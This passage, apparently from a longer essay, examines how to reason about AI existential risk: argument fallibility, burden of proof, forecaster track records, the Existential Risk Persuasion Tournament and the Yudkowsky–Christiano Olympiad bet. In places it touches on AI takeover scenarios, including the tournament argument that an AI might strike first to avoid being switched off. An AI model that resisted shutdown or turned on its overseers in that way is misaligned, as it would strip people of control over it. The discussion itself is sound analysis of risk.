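Kruel wanted to allow for mistakes but had no formula for doing so. Ord and two colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already published one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, started from the observation that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

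P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader thinks that if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Multiplying these two probabilities gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

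The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divided errors into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

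Alexander made the same point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A programmer will introduce a fatal bug more often than once in a billion times, so nobody should be that confident in the result. If the model is flawed, Alexander argued, people have no reason to move away from their earlier belief, which in this case was about 50%. This was his answer to the possible objection that a bug is as likely to make the figure too low as too high.

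### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. An influential analysis used this fact to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year.

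That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was supposed to measure. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed a gap in the analysis. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the gap was harmless, but nobody could have known that when the collider started.

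The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it might create black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a series of safety arguments, some of which would hold even if others failed. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke in a talk of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰, vastly smaller than the chance that he had overlooked something.

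Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but did not think it settled the matter. They imagined a society that would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of destruction given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

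The weakest part of their case is the estimate of P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. The formula is correct, but the result depends heavily on this number, which is the one people know least about. A mistake in a safety report doesn't make a harmless machine dangerous, and most mistakes a physicist might make would not mean that black holes would destroy the Earth. The collider has since run without disaster, but that would almost certainly have happened even if the risk had been one in a million.

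### Applying the same doubt to a predicted catastrophe

Ord and colleagues noted that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 90% chance of destroying humanity. A listener thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 1% if the argument is unsound. The listener should then put the risk at 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 46%. The table shows how this estimate changes with the listener's trust in the argument.

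| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 81% |
| 90% | 50% | 1% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A little doubt about an argument can raise a tiny estimate of risk a thousandfold, but reducing a large estimate to a small one takes a great deal of doubt. To lower an estimate from 90% to one in a million, the listener would have to be about 99.9999% sure that the argument was unsound. That would require extraordinary confidence in the case against it, which might also be flawed.

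The formula is therefore little help to a critic who wants to dismiss the Institute entirely, though it is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of doom. It also doesn't fully answer Kruel's objection, which was to the use of vast stakes and not to the probability, because halving a probability hardly matters when the stakes are 10⁵² lives.

### Why doubt cannot raise every strange claim

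The possibility of a mistake can raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, and it might seem to do the same for any strange idea. Some readers of *Probing the Improbable* worried that the argument would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own paper and found that even with a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's one in a billion should be taken at face value, the estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

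A stricter limit is that the probabilities of incompatible hypotheses can't total more than 100%, which rules out giving every odd disaster a 5% chance. Yudkowsky compared probability to a fixed weight of clay, where putting more on one possibility means taking it from another. Human fallibility therefore can't justify raising all of these probabilities at once.

Alexander's lottery example fits this limit. A person who gives Bob a one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players may be wrong about how the lottery works. It might be rigged, for example, but there is no reason to think it is rigged for Bob rather than another player, so his chance stays at one in a billion.

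Some of Alexander's readers thought the advice about fallibility was already doing harm. One complained that people on LessWrong objected to extremely low probabilities for the existence of God merely because humans tend to be overconfident. The same reader had once estimated a one in 1,000 chance that Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy, was guilty. Others persuaded him that this was too extreme, but he later decided it had been entirely reasonable because he knew the case in detail. Italy's highest court cleared her in 2015.

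Thorstad raised a similar objection in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. He criticised people who defend a bold claim about the distant future by giving it "some nontrivial probability", such as 1%, without new evidence. As a counterexample, he imagined that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and said he would happily give this less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. Countless other stories are just as specific, and since they can't all be true together, most must have tiny probabilities. Repeating the move also lowers the overall probability, since three independent assumptions at 1% each have only a one in a million chance of all being true.

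The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that Thorstad was the one neglecting model uncertainty. Chappell couldn't imagine being confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now. He also objected that Thorstad treated his own priors as the default and expected everyone else to argue against them.

Thorstad's point is strongest against detailed stories. An account of who builds the first AGI, what goals it has and how it defeats humanity has to share the available probability with a vast number of alternatives. But the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century covers all those stories, and the only alternative is that AI won't. Its probability doesn't have to be low just because probabilities must add up to 100%. A sceptic needs an argument against the claim itself, and has to allow for error in that argument too.

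## What evidence a claim about future technology should supply

If sceptics must argue against the Institute's claim, it is fair to ask what evidence the Institute should have supplied first. Several writers proposed standards, which differ partly because each writer had a different decision in mind. Karnofsky was advising donors, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann was worried about what ethicists spend their time on, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were asking what governments may forbid.

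### Karnofsky's tests for the Institute

A donor can judge many charities by whether they repeat something that has worked before. The Institute had no such record, so Karnofsky looked for indirect signs that its staff were suited to the task. He wanted clear published arguments that answered the main objections. He thought that if those arguments were good, claims with such enormous implications should have persuaded a larger number of impressive outsiders. He also wanted to see feedback loops, meaning ways for the staff to find out when they were wrong, and achievements to support their belief in their own rationality.

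Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as endorsers, but he could find no public statement in which either man agreed with the Institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser accepted the criticism but said that, as far as he knew, the Institute had never tried very hard to get endorsements. If so, their absence is weak evidence, because the Institute would probably have lacked them even if its arguments were excellent. Muehlhauser was more impressed that the leading AI textbook had several pages on the risk and on Friendly AI. That shows its authors found the subject worth discussing, but not that they agreed with the Institute.

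Karnofsky suggested that the Institute could test itself by developing useful inventions, preferably ones it could sell. Muehlhauser thought this would distract from its research, and pointed out that a forecast about the next 30 years can't provide quick feedback. But he admitted that the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on similar questions, had published peer-reviewed papers and won major awards.

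Karnofsky also worried about the lack of feedback in the Institute's plan. He expected disaster even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked a proof that an AGI was Friendly, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers still find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but answered that not trying would be worse.

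Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagreed most about rationality. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on the subject and found little to dispute in them. But he wrote that enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player don't show that the writer can play. As evidence of rationality, he wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious prizes, clear innovations or wealth. He also feared that people who think themselves unusually rational will blame other people's irrationality when their arguments fail, instead of re-examining the arguments. Muehlhauser replied that psychologists had found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success. Karnofsky thought it was a strong predictor among people with the advantages that most of the Institute's supporters had. A commenter suggested that both might be right, because psychologists mostly test for obvious errors, such as letting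 a random number influence an estimate, and those errors are rarely what holds a person or an organisation back.

Muehlhauser's own account of the Institute supports the commenter. He wrote that before September 2011 it had no strategic plan, barely any donor database and no proper bookkeeping. Two former employees had stolen about $118,000, more than a fifth of a year's budget, before anyone noticed. When Muehlhauser became executive director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky suggested that the improvements had needed more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of them came straight from a beginner's guide to running a charity, and he blamed "a gap in general rationality". He had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he was an intern in early 2011, but no longer did by May 2012.

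Poor bookkeeping has no bearing on whether a smarter-than-human AI would be dangerous. It matters a lot to donors, who are paying for the competence of the staff, and a little to anyone who can't evaluate the technical arguments and has to rely on the judgement of the people making them.

### Whether the arguments had to answer every objection

Karnofsky's demand for clear arguments bears more directly on the claim itself. His main example was what he called "tool" AI. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way, reporting which action would score highest without carrying it out. The Institute assumed that an AGI would be an agent, acting on the world to pursue a goal. Karnofsky had read a very large share of its published work and found almost no explanation for this assumption.

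In replies that summer, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both argued that tools have hidden dangers too, and that making a tool or an agent safe requires people who can tell from its mathematics what it would do. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so even if the first six teams carefully built tools, the seventh might build an agent.

Yudkowsky also thought the complaint was unfair. Many people each believed they had the one obvious solution to the problem, but their solutions differed. Kurzweil's was to merge humans with machines. Yudkowsky also listed leading AI researchers who had never proposed tool AI. Nobody can publish a reply to every possible objection in advance. But Karnofsky's objection was based on how nearly all existing software worked, and an organisation that predicts a radical break from that software should expect such an objection.

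Muehlhauser argued that the Institute's plan did not depend on a single theory. Karnofsky replied that such a broad mission raised the standard the Institute had to meet. Donors can check whether a charity has delivered a specific theory. If it promises to reduce the risk from AI by whatever means turn out to work, they have much less to check and must place more trust in its people.

### "If and then"

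Nordmann (2007) thought that ethicists, at least, should not consider some claims about future technology at all. He was criticizing the debate over nanotechnology, which some writers expected to make people immortal or connect their minds to machines. *If and Then* describes a sentence that begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, as though the technology were no longer hypothetical. For example, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann wrote that some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder.

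Extrapolation can also make a hypothetical technology seem like an expected one. Paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann answered that nobody had shown that thoughts can be read from a brain in this way, so there was not yet a trend to extrapolate. He also accused enthusiasts of confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build.

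He considered ethical concern a scarce resource. Attention given to imaginary brain implants is taken away from deep-brain stimulation, which already changes patients' moods as soon as it is switched on. He contrasted this with global warming, where people satisfied themselves that the trend was real before discussing what to do.

Nordmann criticized Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and concluded that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof and inferred "both are equally likely" from "we can't be certain". The first charge is reasonable, because Bostrom asked doubters to justify their doubt before he had shown that such machines were coming. The second is too strong, because a possibility can be worth considering even if its probability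 is well below 50%.

The Institute can also use expected value to answer Nordmann. He criticizes treating an uncertain event as certain, but an expected-value calculation multiplies the stakes by the event's probability, and so treats the event as uncertain throughout. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades. But the calculation requires a probability, and Nordmann complained that people had no good grounds for one.

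In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that the concern about speculation was a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would get no ethical guidance while they could still use it, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. She wanted people to focus on whatever would best promote what is valuable, whether or not it was current or likely. She noted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a bad enough outcome even when it is very improbable.

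This is a good reply to anyone who would ban speculation, but it does little to help us choose between speculations. By Roache's standard, an unlikely disaster deserves attention if its probability multiplied by its harm is high enough. Any disaster meets that standard if it is large enough, including the kind threatened in Pascal's mugging.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* tries to distinguish useful speculation from useless speculation. It recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from existing AI systems and institutions. Within that range, ethicists should look for features of a technology that make harm more or less likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. Looking ahead is most worthwhile when progress is fast, discoveries reach the public quickly, outcomes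 could be very good or very bad, and people have some influence over them. The essay's example is software that discriminates against minorities. Researchers warned about it early and developed ways to reduce it, and the essay credits them with keeping the harm smaller than it might have been.

By this standard, the Institute was speculating too far ahead in 2010, when by its own account nobody knew how to build a human-level AI. Its researchers had no plausible design to examine and few means of influencing one. However, a claim that fails this standard can still be true, and may meet it later as technology advances. If a danger develops quickly, claims about it might not meet the standard until little time remains to prevent it.

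### Which forecasters deserve trust

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of AI predictions drew on the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of fields where experts perform well with fields where they perform badly. Experts do better when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. Predicting the arrival of AI is a unique task with almost no feedback, so Armstrong and Sotala expected even real experts to do it badly.

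A study of the 95 predictions with timelines in the Institute's collection reduced each to a single date for human-level AI, then compared experts with non-experts and old predictions with recent ones. The dates differed by many decades. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

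Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that result to a mistake in interpreting the spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The data therefore do not show that experts know no more than other people about when AI will arrive. The forecasts still disagree so widely that most of the forecasters must have been badly wrong.

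Shanteau's conditions are a reason to doubt any confident prediction of when AI will arrive, including the 90% chance by 2025 that Yudkowsky once gave and later disowned. They are equally a reason to doubt a confident prediction that it never will. They are less of a problem for the parts of the Institute's case that others can examine separately, such as the argument that a machine can be very capable without sharing human values.

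### Who has to argue for a probability

On Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objects to assigning claims a 1% probability without enough support. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster is very high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there.

So much depends on this hypothesis because it changes how long humanity can expect to last. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to last about ten centuries, so surviving the present one is worth only a few more centuries. If the risk instead falls to one in a million per century, humanity can expect to last about a million centuries. Even a 1% chance of that adds 10,000 centuries to the expected future, a thousand times the ten centuries expected if the risk stays at 10%.

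Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. Chappell answered that this is not enough to set it aside, because a 1% chance would still dominate the calculation. He was right about that. He also complained that Thorstad had mistaken an explanation of how expected value works for an attempt to prove the chance was 1%. But the size of the chance still matters. With the figures above, the hypothesis adds only about ten centuries if its probability is one in 100,000, and practically nothing if it is 10⁻¹⁵. Thorstad wrote that none of these three probabilities was obviously correct. The versions of the hypothesis that produce the largest values make several strong claims at once, including that the risk will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 and stay low for perhaps a million years or longer.

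Chappell thought that whoever wants to change another person's mind should offer a reason, whether they believe a claim or doubt it. People disagree about which claims are implausible, and he found some of Thorstad's near-zero probabilities much harder to believe than the claims Thorstad assigned them to. He also thought that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because in practice people then give the possibility no weight. Homeowners who ignored the small chance of a house fire because they couldn't calculate it would never buy insurance.

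A reader added a reason to take the hypothesis more seriously than Thorstad's story about endless Christmas carols. Most people want to avoid disasters, so they will probably work to make the world safer, but hardly anyone wants a future of compulsory carols. Thorstad was asking for this kind of argument, although it doesn't show that the risk could stay extremely low for a million years.

Another reader pointed out that even a sound argument for the hypothesis would not be enough. An action that delays the extinction of ten billion people by one second adds only about 317 years of life in total, however long humanity might have lasted. Someone who asks for money to protect a vast future also has to show that the money is likely to secure it. Karnofsky made a similar demand of the Institute.

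Chappell's rule works well for two people trying to persuade each other, but it is less suitable when one wants to restrict what the other may do.

### Risk estimates as a basis for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard because governments can force people to comply. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk of extinction must be able to explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor saw only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic, and thought all three failed.

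An inductive estimate comes from past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have based estimates on animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that none of these is evidence of whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

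A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI starts with a guess about how much computation a human brain performs and assumes that an AGI would need about as much. Even if the guess and the assumption are both right, they don't show whether people could control an AGI.

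That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor described as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one forecasting tournament, estimates from well-informed people differed by a factor of 100 or more. A forecaster with a good record still needs to give reasons. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, their record on elections would not be a good reason to believe it.

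They also argued that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score.

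That figure is so high because few of the events are rare and each forecaster faces different ones, so luck obscures the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore hard to detect, but it can be done. The objection about elections and aliens is stronger, because skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

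Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected exaggeration because of how forecasts are scored. A logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster much more for calling a real danger impossible than for overrating an unreal one, so anyone who is unsure has an incentive to choose a higher number. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the best number to report is the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. That is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs, not an exaggeration, for the same reason that doubts about a safety report raise the estimate of the risk.

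Narayanan and Kapoor made a better case that the people who produce the estimates are not a neutral sample. Many researchers enter AI because they believe it can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. There may also be biases in the other direction, but Narayanan and Kapoor set those aside because they thought people who want to restrict others' freedom must prove their case.

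In their essay, the two recommended policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked whether uncertainty applied in both directions, and thought policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader also asked how they could be so sure that restricting AI development was likely to make extinction more probable. Their claim about restrictions is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they rejected. A government that waits for better evidence is also making a choice, and if the danger is real, the people it harms will not have consented to it.

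Another reader doubted that the estimates had a clear meaning. An asteroid has some chance of hitting the Earth if people do nothing, and a government can compare that with the chance after an attempt to deflect it. AI has no such starting point, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A forecast of a 5% risk is hard to use unless the forecaster says which precautions it assumes.

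In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued that numerical forecasts let people see who has been consistently right about AI progress, and that policymakers can use them alongside other methods, such as planning for several scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that forecasts of progress could be useful if the event was well defined. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as success in graduate-level exams. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the estimate but thought the definition was too weak to matter much for policy.

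Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to numerical forecasts doesn't extend to qualitative arguments. They strongly disagreed with a well-known public statement on AI risk but praised it for being blunt and giving no probability. Forecasters can also fail to convey what they mean when they use numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk of catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

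In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that turning research on a new technology into products often takes time. If that holds for AI, governments can wait longer for evidence. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, some uses of AI will spread slowly, but others could arrive almost overnight because companies can add a new model to software that billions of people already use.

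## How the predictions and the doubts have fared

Many people dismissed the Institute because they thought nobody could predict technology decades ahead, without relying on any theory of evidence. Testing that belief requires a set of old predictions that includes the failures.

### Grading old forecasts

Karnofsky described one such test in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. By then he had changed his mind about AI and was arguing that it could make this the most important century for humanity, so he had a stake in the result. He asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about technology, marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from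 1 to 5. Karnofsky then counted the predictions for dates at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer the common cold, but elsewhere predicted that people would still be looking for a cure. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad and Asimov's impressive, and called the overall picture "fine".

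Stricter grading of other futurists gives much lower scores. On a strict reading of one well-known list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions, only four of the 59 gradable ones came true, or 7%, whereas his admirers often say that 86% of his predictions did. The same strict approach gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%.

The two sets of grades differ partly because they cover different people. Kurzweil expected nearly everything to improve exponentially, and most things didn't. The graders also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. Arb accepted some statements that something "may well" happen, which a strict grader rejects because nothing could prove them wrong. How the graders treated near misses explains less of the difference. If every ambiguous prediction counts as a failure, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%, but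 all three are still several times higher than Kurzweil's.

How the ratings are combined can also change the result. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Karnofsky cited the pooled ratings, of which 52% were "false" and about 12% "true". Averaging the ratings for each prediction first pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, so only three of the 105 predictions come out as "true" and about 30% as "false".

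Even the lowest of these scores, 3%, is 30,000 times one in a million, which is a problem for anyone who gives every bold forecast those odds. Of the 62 difficult predictions by the three novelists that Arb could settle, 25 came true. This is close to the test that one of Yudkowsky's readers wanted for the absurdity heuristic. The result may overstate the novelists' accuracy, because Arb called its highest level of difficulty "prescient", a word that graders would hesitate to use for a prediction that failed. The predictions are also mostly about inventions, and a good record with phones and satellites is weak evidence of how often people are right when they say that an invention will kill everyone.

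### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about such disasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years, and the experts studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them.

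The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so for questions about the years after 2030, they rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the median answers of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts. The table adds the figures for all causes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, where the experts come from every field.

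| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 1% | 6% |

Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only a little of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters said 1% and the experts 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given 0.225% and 2%.

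Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those with high estimates replied that an AI might need to succeed only once and could have reason to strike first to avoid being switched off.

Although the superforecasters put the risk from AI below 1%, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. Hadshar suggested that they thought the field was short of money. The disagreement over the probability mattered less for funding decisions than it might seem.

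Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, wrote that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing clues about the future. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were. This is some reason to distrust their long-range forecasts. But the sceptics were just as hard to persuade, and nobody could soon prove them wrong either.

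The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. The movement looks for the best ways to do good, and concern about AI is common in it. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in strange ideas.

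The wording of the question may matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "one in a million", instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the results.

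### What the near-term questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on them, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities each group had given to four results that AI then achieved. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (math competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students.

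| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each result, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, or six bits in the experts' favour. This figure exaggerates the evidence because the four results are not independent. A forecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all of them wrong.

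The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical participant did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change.

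The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between how accurate participants were and how worried they were about extinction. The near-term results are good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but they don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of the danger.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Olympiad

Yudkowsky had also recorded a probability that an AI would win IMO gold. In November 2021, while arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to develop more smoothly, he and Christiano looked for an event to which they would assign different odds. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

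In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had reached the standard. The table shows the logarithmic penalty described earlier for all four forecasts.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |

Yudkowsky did best of the four, although he too had thought the result unlikely. A forecast of 50% would have beaten all four. One commenter had believed that most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would put the chance above 16%, so Yudkowsky's figure was not especially bold.

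Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit each should get. A gold medal was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on his own, so it would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that. He also warned that the bet mostly tested his guess about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on deeper questions about intelligence. Still, he said a gold might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

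Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model sat two exams of four and a half hours without tools or the internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei also said that OpenAI had not used a method made only for this task. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives the result less weight because both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond anything an AI had done. An easier or harder set of questions could have changed who won the bet.

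### Tools and agents

By late 2026 an Olympiad medal looked modest. In November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with the help of AI. The same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP are different, settling a relative of the P versus NP problem open since the late 1970s. People who thought the Institute's claim absurd because machines would never do original intellectual work were wrong. The proofs support the first step of Karnofsky's 2012 summary, that machines might come to outthink people. They are much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which such a machine turns on humanity.

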